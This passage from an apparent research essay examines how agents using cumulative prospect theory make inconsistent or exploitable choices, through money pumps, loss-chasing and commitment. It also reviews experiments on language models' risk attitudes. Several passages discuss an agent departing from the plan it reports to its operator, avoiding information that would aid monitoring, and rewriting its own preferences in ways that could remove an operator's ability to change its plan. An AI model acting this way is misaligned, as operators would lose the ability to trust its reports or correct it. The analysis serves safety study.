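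When the risks are linked, narrow bracketing can go wrong more simply. Suppose one agent can take $40 or a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and a second agent can take $40 or a bet that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. With the 1992 parameters, each bet is worth about $37 to a CPT agent, so both agents take the $40. Their owner gets $80, when taking both bets would have guaranteed $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that any narrow bracketer that isn't risk-neutral can choose badly when gambles are linked, so CARA doesn't prevent the problem. Copies of one AI system may often face linked risks, because they respond to the same markets, suppliers or software faults.

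### Whether scoring the whole return repairs it

If both choices fall within one episode and the agent scores the total return, as in Lepel and Barakat's method, it won't prefer the dominated pair, because the proof above applies to the total as well as to a single gamble. Lepel and Barakat also show that the only record of earlier events the agent needs is a running total of its reward.

Scoring the total does not make a CPT agent cautious, though. Given all four combinations in the example, the agent takes both gambles, which leaves it with a 56% chance of losing $1,000, whereas the two sure options would have cost it $501. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's London experiment, 51% of the participants who saw the combined options also took both gambles.

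Scoring the total can also correct excessive caution. An agent with the 1992 parameters refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If it scored each bet separately, it would refuse 100 such independent bets, giving up an average gain of $5,000 to avoid about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. If it scored all 100 together, it would accept them.

But an episode usually covers one task, and a deployed agent may perform thousands, so scoring each episode's total still leaves the agent bracketing narrowly between episodes. Grouping tasks helps somewhat. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study decision makers who evaluate some sources of income together and others separately, and show that broader groups make dominance easier to satisfy. A mixed objective would not remove the problem entirely, because Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that even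 a small weight on separate outcomes can produce a dominated pair of choices, at least for agents that use true probabilities and have a smooth utility curve other than CARA.

To rule out dominated combinations entirely, the agent would have to carry a running total and a single reference point from one task to the next. After a bad start, it would then begin new tasks in the loss region, where it might gamble to break even. The simplest remedy for this loss-chasing is to reset the reference point before each choice, but that is a form of narrow bracketing, so a designer who uses it on a CPT agent gives up the guarantee against dominated combinations.

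## Broken plans and money pumps

Scoring the whole return keeps a CPT agent from choosing dominated combinations, but an agent that ranks complete plans can pick one, find that everything goes as expected, and still want to abandon it halfway. A pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on the original prospect theory shows how this happens. The table gives the values with the 1992 parameters.

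| Option | Average payoff | CPT value | Equally good sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | 1,148 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 898 | $2,270 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | 334 | $737 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | 386 | $868 |

The agent prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but it also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In both pairs, the larger prize is four fifths as likely as the smaller one. An expected-utility agent weighs prizes by their probabilities, so it would choose the same prize both times. The CPT agent uses decision weights instead. It values $3,000 at 78% of $4,000, so it chooses the larger prize only if that prize's decision weight is at least 78% of the smaller one's. The figure is 61% in the first pair and 90% in the second, so the agent switches from the smaller prize to the larger one.

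Probability weighting alone causes the reversal. If the agent kept the same value function but used the true probabilities, it would narrowly prefer the chance of $4,000 in both pairs.

### Changing course on arrival

Now suppose the agent first enters a lottery with a 25% chance of winning. If it wins, it can take $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the lottery, planning to take the $3,000 gives it a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives it a 20% chance of $4,000, so it plans to gamble. But if it wins and evaluates its options again, it has to choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and it takes the sure money.

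This is dynamic inconsistency. The agent makes a plan and then prefers to depart from it, even though the plan already covered the case where it wins the lottery. With these prizes, the agent changes its mind whenever its chance of reaching the choice is below about 89%, so the problem is not limited to long odds.

The agent violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should not prefer a 25% chance of B to a 25% chance of A if it gets the same thing in the remaining 75% of cases. Here A is the sure $3,000, B is the 80% chance of $4,000, and the agent gets nothing in the remaining cases. The money managers who bet on the Dow-Jones index violated a closely related version. Winning the lottery makes each remaining outcome four times as likely, but an expected-utility agent satisfies the axiom, so it ranks the two options the same way before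 and after winning.

An agent may not follow the plan it reports to its operator. An operator who approved the plan to gamble would later see the agent take the sure money, although nothing unexpected had happened. That change would make the agent more cautious, but the same mechanism can also make it drop a precaution.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

How the agent behaves depends on whether it foresees the change and whether it can prevent it. A naive agent enters the lottery expecting to gamble but takes the sure $3,000 on arrival. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will switch, so it values its position as a 25% chance of $3,000. A committed agent binds itself at the start and gambles on arrival, although it would choose the sure $3,000 if it evaluated the options afresh.

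The sophisticated agent would pay to be in the committed agent's position. With its present wealth as the reference point, it would pay up to about $50 before the lottery to have someone remove the $3,000 option. An expected-utility agent that faces known odds and no opponents would never pay to lose an option.

When Kahneman and Tversky described the two-stage game and asked participants to decide before the lottery, 78% chose the $3,000 over the gamble. They seem to have ignored the first stage, since most people prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 when it is presented as a single gamble. A designer who wants a human-like agent therefore has to decide whether it should evaluate the whole game or only the stage that contains the choice.

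### Charging for each change of mind

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. The naive agent's two preferences are enough to build one.

1. The agent owns a ticket for the lottery. If the ticket wins, it pays $3,000.
2. A seller offers to change the prize to an 80% chance of $4,000 for a fee of $40. The agent compares a 20% chance of $4,000 with a 25% chance of $3,000 and pays. It would have paid up to about $50.
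3. The seller runs the lottery. Three times in four the ticket loses, and the seller keeps the $40.
4. If the ticket wins, the seller offers to change the prize back to $3,000 for $500. The agent pays, because it values the 80% chance at only $2,270. It would have paid up to about $730.

The agent ends up with its original ticket, minus $40 if the ticket loses and $540 if it wins. The agent loses $165 on average, and the seller takes no risk. The seller could repeat the trades with a new ticket.

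This pump would not work on the sophisticated agent, which would see at step 2 that it was going to change back. Gustafsson (2022) considers such foresight a fair defense. He explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more about the coming offers, so a convincing pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole series in advance.

The book gives such a pump for agents that violate independence. In a version for this example, the agent already owns a ticket whose prize is the 80% chance of $4,000. It knows that if the ticket wins, the seller will offer to exchange that prize for $3,000 at no charge, and that it will accept. Before the lottery, the seller offers to replace the ticket, for $40, with an identical one that can't be exchanged. The agent pays because it reasons that keeping its ticket would give it a 25% chance of $3,000. Whatever happens,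 it ends up $40 poorer than if it had refused both offers.

The second pump is much less harmful. By paying $40, the agent averages $760, compared with $750 if it had kept its ticket and accepted the exchange. It loses only relative to a plan it could not trust itself to follow, which would have averaged $800. Foresight therefore limits the damage in this example, but the agent still pays for something it already had.

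### The gambler who ignores a loss limit

The changes of mind are more dangerous when the agent can keep gambling. Barberis (2012), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, studies a gambler with CPT preferences who can make up to five even bets and leave at any time. The reference point stays at the gambler's wealth on entering. Barberis calculates the CPT value of every strategy for more than 8,000 combinations of parameters. Naive gamblers who enter typically plan to stop if they are losing and continue if they are winning, but then do the opposite.

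For example, suppose the gambler plans to make five $10 bets but leave after the first loss. This plan has a 50% chance of losing $10, a 25% chance of breaking even and a 25% chance of winning between $10 and $50. With the 1992 loss aversion factor of 2.25, the gambler would rather stay out, but with a factor of 1.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the gambler slightly prefers the plan. The plan appeals because it caps the loss at $10 and leaves a small chance of a large win, and probability weighting leads the gambler to overweight that chance.

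A gambler who loses the first bet is below the reference point and keeps betting to win the money back, playing all five bets if the losses continue. But a gambler who wins the first three takes the $30 and leaves, because with only two bets left, a large win is no longer unlikely enough for probability weighting to make it attractive.

In a paper on Barberis's model, He, Hu and colleagues write that the naive gambler's behavior often differs dramatically from the plan. Heimer and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. A safety case therefore can't rely much on a CPT agent's promise to stop after a certain loss unless something other than the agent's current preferences enforces it.

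### The gambler who never stops

Ebert and Strack reach a more extreme conclusion in a model where the gambler can stop at any moment and has no deadline. Their naive CPT gambler never stops, even if the game loses money quickly on average. The gambler always has an attractive plan, which is to quit after either a small further loss, which is likely, or a large gain, which is unlikely. When the small loss comes, the gambler makes a new plan of the same kind instead of quitting. In a casino where the odds favor the house, this continues until the gambler is bankrupt.

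The result needs three main assumptions. Probability weighting must be strong enough relative to loss aversion, as it is with the 1992 parameters. The gambler must be naive. And a small enough gamble with a likely small loss and an unlikely larger gain must always be available. A gambler can often construct such gambles by choosing when to stop, so they don't require a dishonest seller.

The third assumption can fail in a short game of even bets. In Barberis's casino, the gambler eventually has too few bets left to create a long shot, and so may stop. Large, roughly symmetric bets, such as high-stakes hands of blackjack, can have the same effect. But a limit on the number of rounds won't make the gambler stop early if each bet is already a long shot. Ebert and Strack calculate that a naive gambler with the 1992 parameters who can bet on single numbers at French roulette keeps playing until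 the end, however many rounds there are. Each such bet loses 2.7% of the stake on average.

Moving the reference point does not help either, because the result holds for any reference point, including one that changes over time. Resetting it before each choice stops an agent from gambling to recover its losses, but the agent can still gamble because each new long shot looks attractive.

The same reasoning can make an agent wait forever. In another of Ebert and Strack's examples, an investor can exercise an option for a profit at any time, but the price of the underlying asset tends to fall. The naive CPT investor never exercises the option and ends up with nothing. An artificial agent might similarly keep revising a finished product in the hope of an unlikely breakthrough, if each attempt took few resources and it could always plan to stop after the next one.

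Ebert and Strack acknowledge that these predictions are too extreme to describe most people. The predictions also depend on the gambler choosing without randomizing. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that a naive investor who would never stop if limited to definite plans may stop voluntarily when also able to leave some decisions to chance. So a designer can't assume that a CPT agent will gamble forever, but can't rule it out without knowing how the agent plans.

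### Committing to a whole policy

One engineering solution is to choose the policy before the episode begins and never reconsider it. Lepel and Barakat's method does this in effect, because it scores the whole return from the start. A policy trained this way would learn to take the 80% chance of $4,000 when it reaches that choice. The agent then follows the finished policy without recalculating CPT values.

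The protection lasts only while the policy stays fixed. If the agent replans during the task, or resumes training with its current position as a new starting point, it becomes the naive agent. A system that combines a trained policy with fresh reasoning at each step could also undo the commitment.

An agent that commits to a policy may still need to keep track of its reward so far. An expected-utility agent doesn't need this memory if its utility function is exponential, the form that gives constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Lepel and Barakat show that a CPT agent may need it even if its value function is exponential.

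The best policy may also need to randomize. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) contains an example, adapted here, in which someone finds a coupon that pays for one of two bets. The safe bet has a 95% chance of winning €20. The risky one costs an extra €5 and leaves the player €50 ahead with a 51% chance, level with a 5% chance and €5 behind with a 44% chance. Recalculated with the 1992 parameters, the safe bet has a CPT value of 11.1 and the risky one 9.4. But a policy that randomly takes the risky bet one time in twenty has a value of 11.5, because it makes the €50 gain unlikely and probability weighting overweights unlikely large gains.

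Even this policy requires commitment. When the random draw selects the risky bet, the agent can compare the two bets again, and it will prefer the safe one. If it always switches, it is back to a value of 11.1. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2016) shows that a committed casino gambler can also do strictly better than Barberis's plans by using strategies that depend on chance or on the order of wins and losses.

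### How hard the best policy is to find

Brihaye and colleagues analyze the computation for tasks where the reward depends only on which final state the agent reaches first. They prove that the best policy may have to randomize but never needs memory. This doesn't conflict with Lepel and Barakat's result, because their agents collect rewards along the way.

Their method first finds all the combinations of final-outcome probabilities that some policy can produce, then searches them for the one with the highest CPT value. For a risk-neutral agent, the value is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so at least one best combination lies at a corner of this set, where the agent need not randomize. CPT weights probabilities nonlinearly, so the best combination can lie in the interior, which an agent can reach only by mixing policies.

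The curves also make the search harder, because a combination can be better than all its neighbors without being the best overall. Brihaye and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the best CPT value to any chosen precision, with a running time at most exponential in the size of the problem. They also show that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the running time grows rapidly only with one feature of the problem and stays manageable when that feature is small. When there are no choices to make, as in evaluating a finished policy, the computation takes polynomial time.

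Earlier reinforcement learning methods approach an answer as they gather more data, but they give no measure of how close they are. The new algorithm provides one, though it needs an explicit model of the task with all its probabilities. A designer could use it to check a small, well-understood task, but most of the learning agents in the experiments so far had no such model.

### Applying CPT one step at a time

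The other engineering solution is to apply CPT separately at each step, working backwards. In the example, the agent first works out that it would take the $3,000 if it won the lottery, so it treats the lottery as a 25% chance of $3,000. The plan to gamble looks worse from the start, because the agent values the 80% chance at a sure $2,270, and a 25% chance of $2,270 is worth only $558 to it. The agent therefore plans to take the $3,000 and does so. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used this general approach for their agents on a grid.

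This makes the agent consistent but changes its preferences. The agent values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $868 if one draw decides the outcome, but at $558 if two draws produce the same 20% chance. It would also choose a 10% chance of $4,000 decided in one draw over a 20% chance decided in two. For anyone who cares only about the final payoff, that choice violates stochastic dominance, so the designer gives up CPT's main guarantee to get consistency.

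The agent can even have a reason to avoid information. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning $4,000, and someone offers to tell it halfway through whether it can still win. The news would split one gamble into two, which the agent values less beforehand, so it would pay not to hear it. This preference is awkward in a system that people expect to monitor its own work.

The effect grows with the number of steps. If a task has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and the agent gets a reward only if all ten succeed, it earns the reward 60% of the time. An agent that applies CPT to the whole return gives that chance a weight of 47%, but one that applies CPT at each step gives it a weight of 10%, because it shrinks each 95% chance to 79% and multiplies the results. If the designer divided the same task into fewer, longer steps, the agent would be less pessimistic, so its attitude to risk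 would depend partly on a programming decision unrelated to risk.

Designers can't avoid this choice simply by replacing CPT with another measure of risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst cases, presents it too. Suppose an agent plans for the worst 10% of cases, and these are the cases where a storm strikes. Before the storm, it judges its storm plans by their average result. If it recalculates during the storm, it looks only at the worst 10% of what could still happen and may choose differently. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares the usual form of CVaR with alternatives that are consistent over time, and uses simulations to show where they lead to different behavior.

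### How much the exploitation argument proves

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that preferences like the CPT agent's are irrational. The argument requires only that an otherwise rational agent with those preferences could, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even if no real seller would exploit it. A safety engineer instead needs to know how much harm the preferences would do in practice. Passing Gustafsson's test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to be safe enough to deploy.

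Resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan one has adopted, is the best-known reply to the argument. A resolute agent with the ticket would refuse the $40 offer, ignore the later $3,000, and gamble as planned. Gustafsson distinguishes several ways of being resolute and rejects them all.

In one version, the agent follows the plan even though it now prefers something else. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about, and the plan no longer serves them once the lottery is over. This objection is serious for a person who deliberates at each step but weaker for a trained policy, which does not deliberate. The policy's owner cares less about whether its actions count as rational than about whether they lose money.

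In another version, the agent makes itself unable to depart from the plan. Gustafsson objects that adopting a plan doesn't take away anyone's ability to break it. A designer can, however, lock a software agent's policy. Gustafsson also objects that locking is an extra option, which the original problem did not include, and that someone could charge for it. This objection applies to an agent that has to buy its commitment, but it matters less when the designer locks the policy before anyone makes an offer.

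An agent could also care directly about keeping its plans or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson thinks this amounts to honoring sunk costs, because the options the agent passed up earlier are no longer available. A designer could still write such a preference into the reward. The agent would then give up other things it values to keep some of its plans, including plans that had become pointless.

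### Refusing suspicious offers

A simpler defense is to have the agent refuse suspicious trades. For example, a rule against paying to reverse a recent trade would stop the four-step pump. But the seller might get around the rule by waiting or using a second account, and the agent would sometimes refuse a reversal it had good reason to make. The rule also has to come from outside CPT, because an agent following CPT alone would accept each trade in the pump.

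The harder problem is that an inconsistent agent can lose money even when nobody sets out to exploit it. Ebert and Strack's gambler loses everything to an ordinary casino, and their investor loses a profit with no counterparty. A research project whose early stages may fail has the same structure as the lottery with a choice at the end. Checks on counterparties would not help in these cases. Someone who did want to take the agent's money could more easily offer the single bets that Azevedo and Gottlieb describe, which work even if the agent never changes its mind.

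Expected-utility agents can also fall into traps. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's winnings. If the agent accepts them all, it has to return everything and pay a penalty. An agent that judges each offer separately has no reason to refuse any of them, even though its preferences are orderly. Gustafsson replies that foresight prevents this, because an agent that predicted it would accept every later offer would refuse the first.

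The example supports the more general reply that every real agent has limited foresight and makes some inconsistent choices, so it would be unfair to compare a real CPT agent with an ideal expected-utility one. But if an expected-utility agent departs from its plan without new information, it has made an error that better planning could correct. A CPT agent may depart from its plan because it has calculated correctly, and better planning can only help it anticipate the change. Its mistakes are also easier to exploit deliberately, because anyone who knows its parameters can work out in advance what it will pay.

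### Whether the agent would change its own preferences

A sufficiently capable agent might prefer to stop being a CPT agent. Before the lottery, the sophisticated agent would pay up to about $50 to bind its later choice, so it would have a reason to edit its own program if that cost less. The naive agent would have no such reason, because it already expects to follow its plan. An agent would therefore have more reason to change itself the better it could predict its own choices.

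In one form of resolute choice, the agent revises its preferences to fit its plan. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the critics, because an agent that has to abandon its preferences to avoid exploitation has in effect conceded that something was wrong with them. In response to evidence that people do not let others money-pump them repeatedly, he says that those who revise their preferences have learned the lesson.

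The agent would not necessarily become risk-neutral, because it would want its later choices to serve the plan it prefers now, and that plan reflects its CPT preferences. Lepel and Barakat give a training formula that suggests what the agent might become. The formula scores each run with a curve that depends on the returns the current policy tends to produce. If the curve were held fixed, the formula would train an ordinary expected-utility agent with that curve as its utility function. In the lottery example, the fixed curve has the same shape as CPT's value function for gains. An agent that used it with true probabilities would narrowly prefer the 80% chance of $4,000, as the original plan required.

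The outcome would also depend on when the agent made the change. An agent that rewrote itself before the lottery would lock in the gamble, while one that could rewrite itself only after winning would lock in the sure $3,000. Two agents with identical parameters could therefore end up with different attitudes to risk, and tests run before the change might not predict either attitude.

An agent that applies CPT one step at a time has less reason to rewrite itself, because it evaluates the future using the choices it will actually make and agrees with those choices in advance. It might still want to combine several steps into one, since it values a gamble more highly when a single draw decides the outcome.

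No experiment has shown CPT agents rewriting themselves, and the ones researchers have built cannot. The argument also assumes that the agent predicts its own behavior accurately and that the change has only small drawbacks. If those conditions held, a designer could remove the agent's incentive to rewrite itself by committing it to a policy from the start. Letting the agent commit itself would be riskier, because it would have a reason to remove options from its future self, possibly including the option to let an operator change the plan.

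## What language models do when offered gambles

Designers chose the risk attitudes of the agents in the earlier experiments. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up loss aversion and other prospect-theoretic attitudes without anyone intending it. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes early experiments with GPT-3 that found human-like framing effects and signs of loss aversion.

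A researcher can fit a cumulative prospect theory curve to almost any set of choices, so a fitted curve doesn't show that a model has a stable preference. The preference is stable only if the model chooses the same way when the wording changes. Even then, it may not carry over from lotteries to giving advice or running a task, where the model's attitude to risk could hurt someone.

### The same odds in different stories

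*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so all three options had the same average. One version of each scenario presented the points as gains and the other as losses prevented. Each model answered each version 25 times. The table shows how often the models chose the safe option.

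| Scenario | Presented as gains | Presented as losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route dispute | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

In the first three scenarios, the models took more risk with losses than with gains, as prospect theory predicts. In the next two, they took about the same risk with both, and in the career scenario they took less risk with losses.

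The championship game is an imperfect test because the team was level in the gains version and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to gamble when far behind, whatever their attitude to losing points. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason, although none of the options could have closed the gap. Language also affected the models' choices. They chose the most aggressive option only once in more than 700 decisions in the English versions of the border, maritime and trade scenarios, but 6% of the time when facing losses in a French version of the border dispute.

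The framing effect disappeared when Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the problems in mathematical notation. Both models rated the options equally good every time. However, o3's published answers assume a linear value function, which makes indifference the only correct answer. So this part of the experiment shows that the models can do the calculation, but it provides little evidence about their own attitude to risk.

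### Fitting the curve

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) checked how well prospect theory describes models' choices before interpreting the parameters. The researchers gave seven models a set of paired lotteries that economists had used with people. They called a fit reliable if its predicted choice rates were off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and it predicted choices clearly better than guessing. The last column below is calculated from their fitted weighting curves.

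| Model | Reliable fit | Loss aversion | Weight on a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.01 | 9.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.57 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.01 | 0.002% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 1.91 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 1.21 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini | Yes | 4.00 | 0.02% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Yes | 1.50 | 8.3% |

Qwen2.5-14B's loss aversion is very close to the human average of 1.955, but prospect theory predicts its choices barely better than guessing. Among the models with reliable fits, loss aversion ranges from almost nothing to 4. Their probability weighting curves differ just as much. Mistral-7B's curve raises a 5% chance of disaster to nearly 15%, while GPT-5-Mini's gives it almost no weight.

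Some of these numbers may reflect the method more than the models. Values such as 0.01 and 4.00 look like the limits of the search. The prompts for GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash also prohibited calculating expected values, so the parameters for these models describe how they choose when they can't use an obvious approach.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages with phrases such as "highly likely". They had first estimated what probability each model takes each phrase to mean by finding the percentage at which it was equally willing to choose the phrase or the number. The new wording should therefore have changed little, but it made choices less consistent and altered the fitted parameters. Part of the change may have occurred because the phrases matched the original percentages only approximately. Still, a parameter measured with exact odds is a poor guide to how a model will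 choose when a user calls something "unlikely".

Prospect theory includes risk neutrality as a special case, so it can fit a language model's choices well even if the model's attitudes to risk aren't human-like. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine chat models a choice between a sure amount and an even gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. Prospect theory fitted the choices of eight models better than simpler alternatives did, but the estimates of loss aversion were only 0.88 to 1.59. Five of the models nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. When the averages were equal, most models usually took the sure amount.

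The same models gave very different answers when asked how an outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. One then rated gains and losses as about equally intense, and the other rated losses as more intense. The ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts themselves did, so they reveal little about which gambles a model would take.

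### What training changes

The exaggerated response to gains may come from the human text that models are trained on. Marks and Vollberg also found it in a version of Llama 3.1 405B with no assistant training, though they call this evidence preliminary.

Later training can move a model away from human behavior. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models chose much as a risk-neutral agent would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The leading conversational models' choices had correlations below 0.5 with that agent's, but they weren't much like people's either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human answers, with a correlation of 0.42.

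Conversational models often changed their choice when the options appeared in a different order or when gains became losses. People were less sensitive to both changes, so the models had not simply inherited human biases. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between conversational and reasoning models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. For example, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B belongs to the conversational group and the mathematical version to the reasoning group.

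They also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, a simplified version of learning from experience. Every leading model then became less risk-neutral and closer to the human answers, and the conversational models shifted by far the most. People became slightly more risk-neutral. A model given a log of past failures may therefore take different risks from one given the failure rate. The study used only three pairs of gambles, which the researchers chose because people tend not to choose the option with the higher average payoff, so the contrast between the groups may be smaller on other gambles.

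Even successive models from one company can differ in how often they accept gambles. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The model version accounted for 73% of the variation in how often they accepted gambles that mixed a gain with a loss, and 46% of the variation for gambles with only losses.

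### Newer models and the average payoff

The best evidence on recent models comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who found that most of these models had moved closer to risk neutrality. One test offered a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble the same as a sure 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 the same as 9.29 and GPT-5.6 the same as 9.49. A risk-neutral agent would score 9.5 on their scale.

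The older models could usually calculate the average too. Most of them stated it even when they chose the option with the lower average, and they rarely got it wrong. They gave details of the scenario more weight than the average, whereas newer models often ignore the scenario. Among answers that followed the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

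Rewording the token gamble or reversing its options hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its valuation shifted by up to 1.5 tokens, depending on details such as whether it saw all the sure amounts at once. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so they show the opposite.)

A model's risk attitude can be stable in one test but not in another. Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the average payoff of a 50-50 gamble from $10 to $10 million, keeping the two outcomes at half and one and a half times the average. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but accepted a sure amount about 8% below the average at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's discount rose from 10% to 24% over the same range. No single curve of the 1992 kind can reproduce these changes, because it implies the same percentage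 discount at every stake (about 10% with the 1992 parameters).

Some models also changed their choices according to who would benefit. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.60 when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a person. Opus 5 valued it at 9.10 and 7.98, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer for everyone, which makes it predictable but could serve a cautious user poorly.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) seems to contradict the trend, since all twelve models tested were risk-averse. Each model chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter. Risk aversion varied nearly fourfold across the models. For example, the fitted preferences imply that Qwen3-8B would choose an investment with an average return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% over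 one with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral-3-8B would choose the reverse.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models and the single-letter format, which leaves no room for written calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering. The twelve models reliably rejected investments that were worse in both return and risk, but adding such an investment to the menu changed how strongly they preferred one of the other two. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to a chosen level of risk aversion, so training can change even a consistent default.

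*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models have stable risk attitudes. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, sorted patients by urgency and chose investments. In each task, they first rated the danger, then decided how much risk to take. Five of the models kept the same ranking from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. A consistent ranking of only five models is weak evidence, and how sharply each model reacted to rising danger changed between tasks. The study measured general boldness, which could be consistent even if loss aversion and probability weighting were not.

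Anyone who relies on a fitted parameter would therefore have to remeasure it for each model version, using the wording, stakes and beneficiary of the intended job. Rare disasters need separate tests, because Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds.

### Gambling until the money runs out

Loss-chasing can only show up over a series of bets. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) looked for it by having six models play a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100, and the model could stop at any time. A bet had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so it lost 10% of the stake on average. In half the games every bet was fixed at $10, and in the other half the model could bet any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule, and the table shows the share that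 ended in bankruptcy.

| Model | Fixed $10 bets | Bets chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 48% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5% |

Some of this gap is mechanical, since a $10 bet cannot wipe out $100 in one round. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test in which both groups had the same maximum bet. One group always had to bet the maximum, while the other could bet less. Averaged over three models, the group with the choice still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

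Further games with Llama-3.1-8B suggest why. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, in 5% when it chose one stake of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake each round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss.

The models raised their bets after losing. When they could choose how much to bet, the share of their balance that they bet rose by 58% on average after a loss. Under fixed bets it rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. But when the models could choose, the share also rose by 28% after a win, so trying to get back to even can't be the whole explanation.

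Starting at its reference point of $100, a CPT agent with the 1992 parameters would refuse this slot machine at any stake. If it were already $10 down, it would rather bet $5 than stop, because a win would bring it back to exactly $100. The models often played even at the start, when they had $100. However, many of the prompts left out the odds or the payout, so playing was not always an obvious mistake.

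In a second game, the models could leave or choose among three investments that each lost 10% on average. Telling them to set their own target raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%, and the share of games in which a model raised its target partway through went from 11–17% to nearly 50%. CPT is one possible explanation, since a model short of its target is in the same position as the sales agent chasing its quota. But the experiment did not test that explanation, and the effect on bankruptcy was small in the two models with public weights. Just telling the models to maximize their reward made no difference in this game. In the slot machine game, an explicit instruction to maximize expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies that came with free betting.

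These six models are small or from earlier generations. A model that follows average payoffs as consistently as GPT-5.6 Sol might stop gambling, at least when the prompt includes the odds.

Loss aversion itself can also make an agent stick with a losing strategy. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compares 16 strongly loss-averse trading agents with 16 weakly loss-averse ones in a simulated stock market. With each of the four language models tested, the strongly loss-averse agents were more likely to keep their trading style after losing money.

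### From lotteries to advice and oversight

None of these experiments measures whether models with more human-like risk attitudes cause less harm. Their results may not even predict what a model does outside a lottery. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models on lotteries, on surveys about risk-taking, and on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Another model then judged which replies to the dilemmas gave riskier advice.

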